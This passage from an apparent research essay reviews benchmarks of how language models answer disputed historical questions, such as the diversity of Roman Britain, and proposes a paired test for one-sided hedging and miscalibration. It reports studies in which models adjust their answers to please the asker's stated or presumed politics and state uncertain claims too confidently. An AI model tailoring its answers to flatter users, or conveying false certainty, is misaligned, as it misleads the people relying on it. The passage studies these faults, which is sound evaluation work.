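If someone added Roman Britain to the test anyway, the factual account might say that a fifth of the population had foreign ancestry, and the revisionist account that everyone was native. A model that wrote "a fifth of the population was foreign" would pass, although it overclaims. A more careful model that applied the figure only to the people sampled could lose marks, because faults such as mild hedging or soft language put an answer in "mostly factual", the second-best category on the team's scale.

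False balance causes a similar problem, because the judges had no category for unresolved disputes. Giving two accounts equal weight is a fault when one of them is Soviet propaganda, but it may be the right answer when specialists are divided, as they are over whether to estimate ancestry from skeletons.

The test is even harder to apply to earlier periods because all its events date from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, which left far more documents than Roman Britain did. The researchers compiled the accounts from scholarly and archival sources, but no professional historian took part. That matters less for the Kyshtym disaster than it would for a skeleton whose ancestry is disputed because laboratory methods give different answers.

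The design could still test the settled parts of the subject. The evidence that people from elsewhere in the empire lived in Roman Britain is strong enough to treat it as fact, and "everyone there was a native Briton" is a real claim that contradicts it.

### Attested and inferred facts

A test built by historians and archaeologists comes closer to measuring how models handle open disputes. It draws on the Seshat Global History Databank, which records what scholars know about more than 600 past societies, mostly from between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Each entry has a reference and usually a written justification. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned about 36,000 of these entries into multiple-choice questions for *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. Each question asks whether something, such as writing, was present,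 absent, inferred present or inferred absent in a given society at a given time. "Inferred" means that direct evidence is missing or sparse but indirect evidence points one way.

The team tested seven models in August 2024. The models scored between 33.6 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B) and 46.0 per cent (GPT-4-Turbo), where guessing would score 25. These figures are *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's success rates on the four kinds of answer, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. When the models had only "present" and "absent" to choose from, they scored between 57.6 and 63.2 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

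The two-choice scores are much higher because guessing is right more often with two choices than with four. GPT-4-Turbo's score was 28 per cent of the way from guessing to perfect with four choices, but only 20 per cent with two. It often failed to identify whether the thing had existed, and this was probably a bigger difficulty than telling attested facts from inferred ones.

Models did somewhat better on very early societies. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55 per cent for 8000 to 6000 BC and 39 per cent for the period after AD 1500. Perhaps a model can answer many questions about a Neolithic village without knowing anything specific about it, because Neolithic villages in general had no coins or law courts. GPT-4-Turbo scored 45.5 per cent for the first five centuries AD, but this is only a rough guide to how well it knew Roman Britain, because the project chose no societies from Britain.

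Distinguishing attested facts from inferred ones is useful for disputed populations. People from North Africa can be labelled "present" in Roman Britain because inscriptions name them, while people we would call black today are "inferred present" because the evidence for them is indirect. A model that stated both claims with equal confidence would be badly calibrated, even if both are true.

The test has no answer choice for "unknown" or "disputed", although the Seshat databank records both. Hauser and colleagues mention that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population range from 50 million to over 150 million. A system asked for that number should give the range, but a four-choice question can't test whether it does.

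Results for newer models are hard to find. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a page of results for the same test, lists only the original seven. Its scores are higher than the original ones, with Llama-3.1-70B first at 53 per cent, apparently because the page gives the plain share of correct answers instead of balanced accuracy, not because the models improved. Since 47 per cent of the correct answers are "present", a program that always answered "present" would beat two of the seven models.

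Other recent work suggests that newer models may still have this problem. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), a comparison of five history tests, found that performance fell sharply as questions moved from multiple choice to open-ended answers and from Western to global history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which tests models on open-ended questions from Polish school-leaving exams, cites an earlier finding that models do worse on material from outside the English-speaking world. This could affect answers about medieval Bohemia, where much of the scholarship is in Czech and German. In *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues looked for models trained specifically to reason step by step about archaeology and history, and found none.

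Historians who write tests also tend to leave out the disputes. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 400 questions about China's imperial examinations, written by historians with 10,891 scoring criteria. The reference answers list several viewpoints where an issue is unsettled, which is a good model for answers about Roman Britain. But the researchers discarded questions that were too contested for them to define stable criteria, and only 97 of the criteria concern bringing different viewpoints together. Even without those questions, the best of the 18 models they tested struggled with complex research tasks.

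### Hedging when nobody asks for it

A model may know the facts without its wording showing how sure a reader should be. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined how five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worded their answers to 142 factual questions, mostly about trivia, geography, medicine and common misconceptions. They asked each question in full and again with the key detail removed, so that a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They recorded the hedges the models used without being asked about their confidence.

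Models hedged in 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, and 64 per cent of them were. But a user who trusted every answer without a hedge would still have been misled 40 per cent of the time.

The details removed from the questions are only part of the explanation. When the questions were asked in full, models still hedged just 22 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with 8 per cent of their right ones.

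Some answers classed as "no hedge" may have expressed uncertainty, because the two raters counted only wording such as "I think" or "might" as hedged. They put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements, so an answer that black people "very probably" lived in Roman Britain might have counted as unhedged. The models also had a standing instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and those that could reason at length were run with the least reasoning their settings allowed. Products with other instructions might hedge more.

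When the key detail was missing, the models responded with a clarifying question or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they usually guessed, and only 27 of 471 such answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. This suggests that models may handle questions such as "Was Roman Britain diverse?" poorly, because a system needs to specify which meaning of "diverse" it is using.

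The study also shows how a test can penalize good answers. Both raters had marked many requests for clarification as errors. Because they agreed closely, comparing their labels didn't reveal the problem, and the team changed 247 labels after checking them against its own rules. Raters of history answers could easily make the same mistake by marking "nobody knows" as an error when it is correct.

Sadi and colleagues could look up the answers to all 142 questions, so an ideal model would hedge only when it was likely to be wrong. In disputed history, a correct answer often needs a hedge because the evidence is weak, however much the model knows. Their results are good evidence that models can sound too sure, but don't show whether models hedge disputed claims in the right places or hedge more in one political direction.

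### Errors that lean one way

*Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) measured the direction of models' errors about past weather. The researchers gave six models 702 quotations about the weather, mostly in German, from documents written between 1500 and 2000. For each one, the models estimated how cold or warm the month had been on a scale from −3 to +3, and the researchers compared the estimates with values that climate historians had assigned.

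All six models erred on the cold side for quotations from the sixteenth, seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and their errors shifted towards the warm side in later quotations, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. The shift is small, since the year of a quotation explains only about 1 to 5 per cent of the variation in the errors. But it went in the same direction in models from six different companies, so it is probably not due to chance.

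The historians' values are only partly independent of the quotations. Both come from the same database of documents, but the method behind the values also uses instrument readings, where these exist, to set the scale. The sample is also uneven after 1900, because the researchers balanced cold, neutral and warm months only for earlier years. The drift was still clear within cold months alone, though the researchers report this check for only one model.

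The direction of the models' error is better established than its cause. Creanga and Dinu think the models project today's warmer world onto the past, but that should produce warm errors in every century, and the models erred on the cold side before 1800. When Creanga and Dinu removed explicit dates from the quotations, the drift stayed about the same in the four models they retested. The models may have responded to old spelling, or to differences between chronicles and newspapers.

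An overall score on a test of disputed history can hide a bias in one direction. In the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tracked changes in temperature about as well as a simple program based on word frequencies, but its average error was nearly twice as large because it so often guessed too warm. Two language models could likewise answer the same number of questions about Roman Britain correctly while one exaggerated the province's diversity and the other understated it.

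### What nobody has tested

Researchers have tested pictures of past populations, though with older image generators and doubtful answer keys. For written answers, no published study appears to have measured:

- how often models present a contested claim as settled, for example that African families were typical of Roman Britain
- how often they cast doubt on a well-supported finding, such as the continental migration to early medieval England or the West African ancestry of the girl buried in Kent
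- whether they hedge claims of more diversity differently from equally well-supported claims of less
- how often they still call the Beachy Head Woman African, with or without search
- whether an instruction to be neutral or inclusive changes any of this.

Critics can point to examples of AI systems exaggerating the diversity of the past and of AI systems erasing it. The pictures Gemini generated in February 2024 are a well-documented case of exaggeration, but they are weak evidence about what Google's language models write today and no evidence about other companies' models. Language models make errors of wording, omission and false balance on other subjects, so they probably make them about past populations too. It is unknown how often they do so, or whether the errors favour one side.

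## Measuring whether a model hedges more in one direction

If a model writes that black people "may" have lived in Roman Britain, it could be hedging more on claims of greater diversity, or it could be cautious about everything. To find out which, a tester has to ask it about an equally well-supported claim of less diversity and see whether it writes "may" there too.

### Paired tests of political bias

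Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in autumn 2025. The tests mostly concern American politics, but parts of their methods would work for history.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics, each pair asking for help from opposing political positions. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, how far each acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model had refused. The share of pairs with equally helpful answers ranged from 66 per cent for Llama 4 to 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Anthropic's own models at 94 and 95.

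The grade for opposing views comes closest to measuring hedging. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader looks for counterarguments, caveats and statements of uncertainty. It gives 1 to a clear, confident answer and 5 to one so hedged that its position is hard to make out. But Anthropic averages this grade across the two answers in a pair, so a model that hedged only conservative arguments could get the same score as one that hedged both sides equally. Anthropic has published the requests and the grading instructions, so anyone could rerun the test and compare the grades for the two sides.

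Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of their grades for equal helpfulness. This figure overstates their consistency because most pairs passed, and two graders who nearly always answered "pass" would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.55, implying that chance alone would have produced about 82 per cent agreement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes some of the disagreement to GPT-5 sometimes passing a pair in which one answer only remarked that the issue was complex. A grader that does this would miss a common way of dismissing a finding about the past.

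OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from angrily liberal to neutral to angrily conservative. A model grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as one-sided coverage or belittling the user's view. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Angry liberal questions shifted the answers more than angry conservative ones did.

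The five wordings are worth copying. However, hedging is not one of the five kinds of bias OpenAI measured, and its test left out web search, which supplies many answers about history. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that figure is of little use here because most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a team led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety looked more directly for one-sided caveats (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They gave models matched requests on 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, and scored whether the two answers had similar rhetoric and framing. They scored helpfulness separately because a model that hedges everything does well on similarity but badly on helpfulness.

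GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent for similar rhetoric on this test, but 90 per cent when Phan and colleagues gave it Anthropic's test. A claim that a model is "even-handed" therefore means little without the name of the test.

All of these tests assume that both sides deserve similar treatment, but two claims about Roman Britain deserve similar confidence only if the evidence for them is similarly strong.

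### Choosing the pairs

A test for disputed history should therefore match claims by how well specialists think the evidence supports them. These are possible pairs:

| More diversity | Less diversity | Probable support |
|---|---|---|
| One of the seven Roman men from York in the 2016 DNA study had Middle Eastern ancestry | The other six descended mostly from Iron Age Britons | Strong |
| York's Ivory Bangle Lady had some African ancestry | The Southwark girl with the leopard knife had only European ancestry | Tentative |
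| Black people were common in fourteenth-century London | No black people lived in medieval Bohemia | Weak |

The York pair is the best of these because both claims come from one study, so they share a method and a publication date. If the tester had instead compared the man with Middle Eastern ancestry to the Beachy Head Woman, a difference in hedging might only mean that the model's training text predated the 2025 result.

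Each member of a panel of archaeologists, historians and geneticists should independently rate the probability, from 0 to 1, that each claim is true on present evidence. The tester records the average and the spread. Specialists' political views could also affect their ratings, so some of them could rate a version that hides the group's name, such as "a skull measurement assigned one skeleton to group A". If the ratings change a lot when the name appears, and the group's rarity doesn't explain the change, the panel may be biased.

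The claims in a pair should also have the same form. Claims of more diversity are often about one person, while claims of less diversity are often about a whole population. A model that hedges every sweeping statement would look politically biased if the tester paired these two kinds of claim.

Some claims have no clear political direction. The claim that early medieval England saw a large migration emphasizes newcomers, but English nationalists also used to prize it. The tester could ask people of different politics which side they would expect to quote each claim, and leave out the claims on which their answers differ.

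### Asking with and without political cues

The tester should put each claim to the model in several wordings, each in a new conversation. The wordings should include a plain question, a request for a caption and a request for a fact check, because in earlier tests the form of a request affected how accurate the answer was. Half the wordings should invite a yes and half a no. Otherwise, a model that tends to agree with what it reads would hedge less on the claims the tester had phrased positively.

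Questions in the first round contain no political cues (for example, "Did anyone with Middle Eastern ancestry live in Roman York?"), but a model may still guess who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models on American survey questions and changed only how the asker described themselves. On the 500 questions that most divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 per cent of the time when the asker gave no identity. This fell to 14 to 43 per cent when the request began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", but rose only to 85 to 93 per cent when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat.

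Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to guess who was posing the questions when no identity was given. The models usually guessed a researcher, pollster or academic, and predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that tests of political bias partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to suit the presumed tester.

There is strong evidence that models adapt to a stated identity, but weaker evidence on how much of the leaning in ordinary tests comes from accommodating a presumed academic. When the asker claimed to be a retiree or an ordinary American, answers moved only about 0.03 to the right, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican on the same questions. If the models had been leaning left mainly to accommodate a presumed academic, claiming to be a retiree should have made more difference. Some models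 may also have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, which probably explains part of the effect, according to the paper.

In a history test, the tester should ask each question without a cue about who is asking, then repeat it with the asker identified as a pupil, as a retiree and as a museum visitor, and report the results for each condition.

The second round adds political cues. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) is a good template because it varied three kinds of cue separately: loaded terms, slanted premises and facts about the user. Changing a term, such as from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants", reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for closed ones. The user's stated ideology had much more effect than their race, gender,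 age or education.

Loaded terms are risky in a history test because they can change the question. "People from elsewhere in the empire" includes Gauls, while "people of colour" normally doesn't, so a model should answer the two versions differently. It is safer to keep the question the same and put a remark before it, such as "I'm tired of woke history" or "I'm tired of whitewashed history". Comparing these with a non-political remark, such as "I'm worried about getting this wrong", would show whether the model is reacting to the politics or just to a user expressing feelings about the subject.

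It is hard to predict which way a user's doubt will shift a model's answers. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small open models with users who doubted established science. On climate change, Llama used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when the user was strongly sceptical, while Mistral hardly changed. On vaccines, Llama's rebuttals of myths became weaker. When the user stayed sceptical for five turns, Llama's statements of fact weakened but its corrections of myths grew stronger, so its average barely changed. A history test should include a few such conversations and report more than the average.

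### Scoring a hedge

Coders need a definition they can apply to any answer. One option is to estimate the probability that a reader would give the claim after reading the answer:

hedge score = 1 − probability the answer conveys

A claim stated flatly scores about 0, and one whose wording makes it sound 70 per cent likely scores 0.3. A flat denial scores 1, but coders should also mark it as a denial, because denying a claim is stronger than hedging it.

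Small steps matter on this scale because coarse grades can miss an effect. In Cheon's study, a model's grades from 0 to 3 showed almost no effect of scepticism, but finer measures of the same answers did show one.

People differ in how they interpret words of probability, and so do models. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 such words into percentages and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, but put "possible" at about 51 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for people. A model judge that read "possible" this way would give it a hedge score of 0.49 instead of 0.63. The error would cancel out if the tested model used the word equally often for both kinds of claim, but would distort the result if it used "possible" for one kind and "probable"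 for the other.

Even the average probability people assign to "possible" is misleading, because some take the word to mean close to zero and others close to fifty-fifty. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores an answer's confidence as a spread of readings instead of a single number. A history test can do something similar by having several people code each answer and keeping all their scores.

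Another fault in model judges could create the asymmetry the test is meant to detect. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked models how confident a speaker was about a statement. Most of the models interpreted the speaker's words much as people do, but whether the statement was actually true affected their answers more than it affected people's. If a judge treats claims of less diversity as more plausible, it may read "probably" as more confident in those claims than in others.

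The tester can reduce this problem by replacing the claim with "claim X" before the judge sees the answer. To check that this worked, the tester can put each claim of a pair into the same sentence, for example "It is probable that...", and see whether the judge gives both versions the same score.

The tester also needs to check the judge against people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this for yes-or-no verdicts. People and the judge both score a sample of answers, and the tester uses the judge's error rates in the sample to correct its verdicts on the rest. The formula for correcting a count of skulls also works here, with hedged answers in place of skeletons of African ancestry.

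The error rates have to be estimated separately for each kind of claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model hedges exactly half its answers on both sides. The judge wrongly flags 10 per cent of unhedged answers everywhere, but detects 90 per cent of hedges on claims of more diversity and only 75 per cent on claims of less:

| | More diversity | Less diversity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
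| True share hedged | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Judge's uncorrected count | 50% | 42.5% | 7.5 points |
| Corrected with one average detection rate | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Corrected with separate rates | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The shared correction makes the false asymmetry larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a similar warning about using one correction for several models, and adds that when two models nearly tie, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead.

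### Calculating the asymmetry

The tester first averages the hedge scores for each claim over all its wordings. This matters because 40 pairs asked in five wordings are still only 40 pairs. Then:

asymmetry = average of (hedge on the more-diversity claim − hedge on its less-diversity partner)

A positive result means that the model hedges claims of more diversity more heavily, and a negative one means the reverse.

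Suppose a test has 40 pairs. The average hedge score is 0.62 for claims of more diversity and 0.41 for claims of less, so the asymmetry is 0.21. The differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error is that figure divided by the square root of the number of pairs:

0.40 ÷ √40 = 0.063

The 95 per cent interval is 0.21 ± 1.96 × 0.063, or about 0.09 to 0.33. (All these figures are invented.) Chance in the choice of pairs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the differences vary widely between pairs, with a standard deviation nearly twice the average. If they follow a bell curve, the model hedged the less-diversity claim more heavily in about 12 of the 40 pairs. A critic who cited only those 12 could make the model look biased in the opposite direction.

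The specialists may not have rated the two sets as exactly equal. A regression allows for this by estimating how hedging depends on support and direction together:

hedge = *a* + *b* × (1 − support) + *d* × direction

Here "support" is the panel's average rating, and "direction" is 1 for a claim of more diversity and 0 for a claim of less. *b* measures how much hedging rises as support falls, and *d* is the difference in hedging between the two directions when support is equal.

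Suppose that the panel rated the claims of more diversity 0.10 lower on average and that *b* is 0.8. The weaker evidence then justifies 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 of the difference, and *d* is 0.21 − 0.08 = 0.13. Even if the 0.08 were exact, the interval around *d* would run from about 0.01 to 0.25. So the adjusted result is suggestive, but much less secure than the original 0.21.

The 0.08 is approximate because specialists' ratings are uncertain, and noise in them tends to make *b* too small. If noise had reduced *b* from 0.8 to 0.4, we would attribute only 0.04 of the difference to the gap in support and calculate an asymmetry of 0.17. Matching the pairs closely at the start is the best way to limit this error, since a small gap in support needs little adjustment.

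The tester should run this calculation separately for each political cue. A model might have an asymmetry of 0.20 when the user complains of woke history and −0.20 when the user complains of whitewashed history. The average would be zero even though the model was adjusting its hedging to please each user.

### Equal hedging can still be badly calibrated

A model that says "possibly" about everything gets a hedge score of 0.5 on every claim and has an asymmetry of zero. But suppose the panel rated half the claims on each side 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The model is then underconfident by 0.4 about the strong claims and overconfident by 0.2 about the weak ones, for an average error of 0.3.

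For each claim, the calibration error is the gap between the confidence an answer conveys and the support for the claim:

calibration error = |(1 − hedge) − support|

Researchers normally measure calibration by checking how often a model's answers are right, as Yeh and colleagues do with questions that have known answers. Nobody can do that for the ancestry of a disputed skeleton, so a test has to use the panel's rating in place of a known answer. The test should report the average calibration error for each direction alongside the asymmetry.

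Some evidence suggests that calibration is a bigger problem than neutrality. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how models answer questions about elections from evidence supplied to them. Most of the faults were in handling uncertainty and staying faithful to the evidence, not in neutrality. When the evidence was vague or contradictory, as much of the evidence about past populations is, models often answered confidently without mentioning these flaws.

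A model can also judge the evidence correctly and still choose the wrong word. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated forecasts and a list of phrases running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same forecast, but they didn't reliably choose stronger phrases for higher probabilities. Giving them the key figures already worked out didn't solve this. Six of the nine were small models, and the scoring also penalised models for not using all the phrases, so a leading model in ordinary use may do better than this result suggests.

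A history test could therefore add a condition in which the tester includes the panel's rating in the question. If the asymmetry disappears, the model had probably misjudged the evidence. If it remains, the problem is more likely to be how the model expresses its confidence.

### Finding the cause

To tell whether an asymmetry comes from the training text, training on human preferences, system instructions or search, the tester can run the same pairs on different versions of the system. A *base model* has learned only from the training text, and a *tuned model* has also had the later training that turns it into an assistant. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

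| Version | Asymmetry after allowing for support |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01 |
| Tuned model alone | 0.11 |
| Tuned model with system instructions | 0.12 |
| Tuned model with search | 0.11 |
| Tuned model with both | 0.13 |

Most of the asymmetry here appears with tuning, so the developer should look first at what the raters preferred. If the figure had risen from 0.01 to 0.13 only when the tester added system instructions, the wording of those instructions would be the likely cause. Instructions and search can interact, so it is important to test them both separately and together. For example, an instruction to "present both sides" may have little effect until search supplies a page from each side.

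Only developers can run the comparisons in every row of the table for closed products. Outsiders can compare base and tuned versions of open-weight models. They can also often test a closed model through its programming interface, without the instructions that the company's own app adds.

Existing research doesn't justify assuming in advance that one training stage is responsible. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of open models and found more left-leaning than right-leaning content. The political positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' answers, and in most cases the correlation was already present in the base model. This suggests that the training text influenced the answers, although a correlation doesn't prove it.

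*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of models. One model's average bias score was 12.8 before tuning and 28.7 after it, with a wide margin of error. Another's was 9.2 before and 9.4 after. The effect of tuning may therefore vary greatly between models.

Base models are also awkward to test because they continue text instead of answering questions. The tester normally has to show them a few example questions and answers first. In the same study, the base version of the OLMo model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. In a history test, such answers would have looked perfectly consistent, but they would not have shown how the model weighs evidence.

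To isolate the effect of search, the tester can give every version the same saved pages. Some sets of pages should contain clear evidence, some vague or contradictory evidence, and some none, much as in *Polistemics*. If the model treats both sides equally with saved pages but not with live search, the search engine is probably returning better or more confidently worded pages for one side.

### Correcting the cause and testing again

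A developer can reword a system instruction in an afternoon, and can change a search tool to favour scientific abstracts over news reports. Correcting faults that come from the training text or from tuning usually requires further training.

Phan and colleagues show that such training can work. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 requests. For half of these, a judge gave the highest reward to answers midway between a left-leaning sample and a right-leaning one, and reduced the reward for vague or unhelpful answers so that the model couldn't succeed by hedging. The model's score for similar rhetoric rose from 21 to 62 per cent, and for helpfulness from 52 to 95 per cent. On Anthropic's test, which the team hadn't used for training, the model's score rose from 82 to 98 per cent.

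A developer who borrows the method for claims about the past should reward answers whose confidence is close to the panel's rating, wherever that falls between the two political sides. The midpoint between the sides is the wrong target. For example, nobody has evidence for the position halfway between "Roman Britain was as diverse as modern London" and "everyone there was a native Briton."

Instructing a model to be even-handed may only replace one fault with another. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's own even-handedness instruction, the answers became more similar in rhetoric but less helpful by about the same amount.

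Yeh and colleagues correct a model's hedging without retraining it. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts that figure using past accuracy, and has a language model rewrite the answer with hedges that fit the adjusted figure. This reduced calibration error by up to 58 per cent on questions like those used to set it up. But the system adjusts every answer with the same curve, so if a model sounded 40 per cent sure of one claim and 60 per cent sure of a paired claim with equal support, the rewritten answers would normally still differ in confidence.

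After any correction, the tester should repeat the whole test with new pairs, because the model may simply have learned the old ones. The aim is not an asymmetry of zero if the two sets of claims differ in support. Suppose the panel's average ratings in the worked example were 0.60 for claims of more diversity and 0.70 for claims of less. Well-calibrated hedge scores would then average 0.40 and 0.30. These are some possible results:

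| | Hedge, more diversity | Hedge, less diversity | Difference | Excess hedging on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.22 and 0.11 |
| Hedge both sides heavily | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.22 and 0.32 |
| Overcorrected | 0.30 | 0.41 | −0.11 | −0.10 and 0.11 |
| Well calibrated | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 and 0 |

Hedging heavily on both sides removes the difference but makes the answers worse. The overcorrected model used to dismiss claims of more diversity and is now too confident about them, while it still hedges claims of less diversity too much. The well-calibrated model has a difference of 0.10, all of which the evidence justifies.

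A retest also needs enough pairs to detect a small remaining bias. With a standard deviation of 0.40, narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side of the estimate would take about 250 pairs. Specialists would have to rate about 500 claims, and it may be hard to find that many about Roman Britain and medieval Europe with a clear political direction and a good match. With 40 pairs, a developer could show that a large asymmetry was gone, but not that the model now treats the two sides alike.
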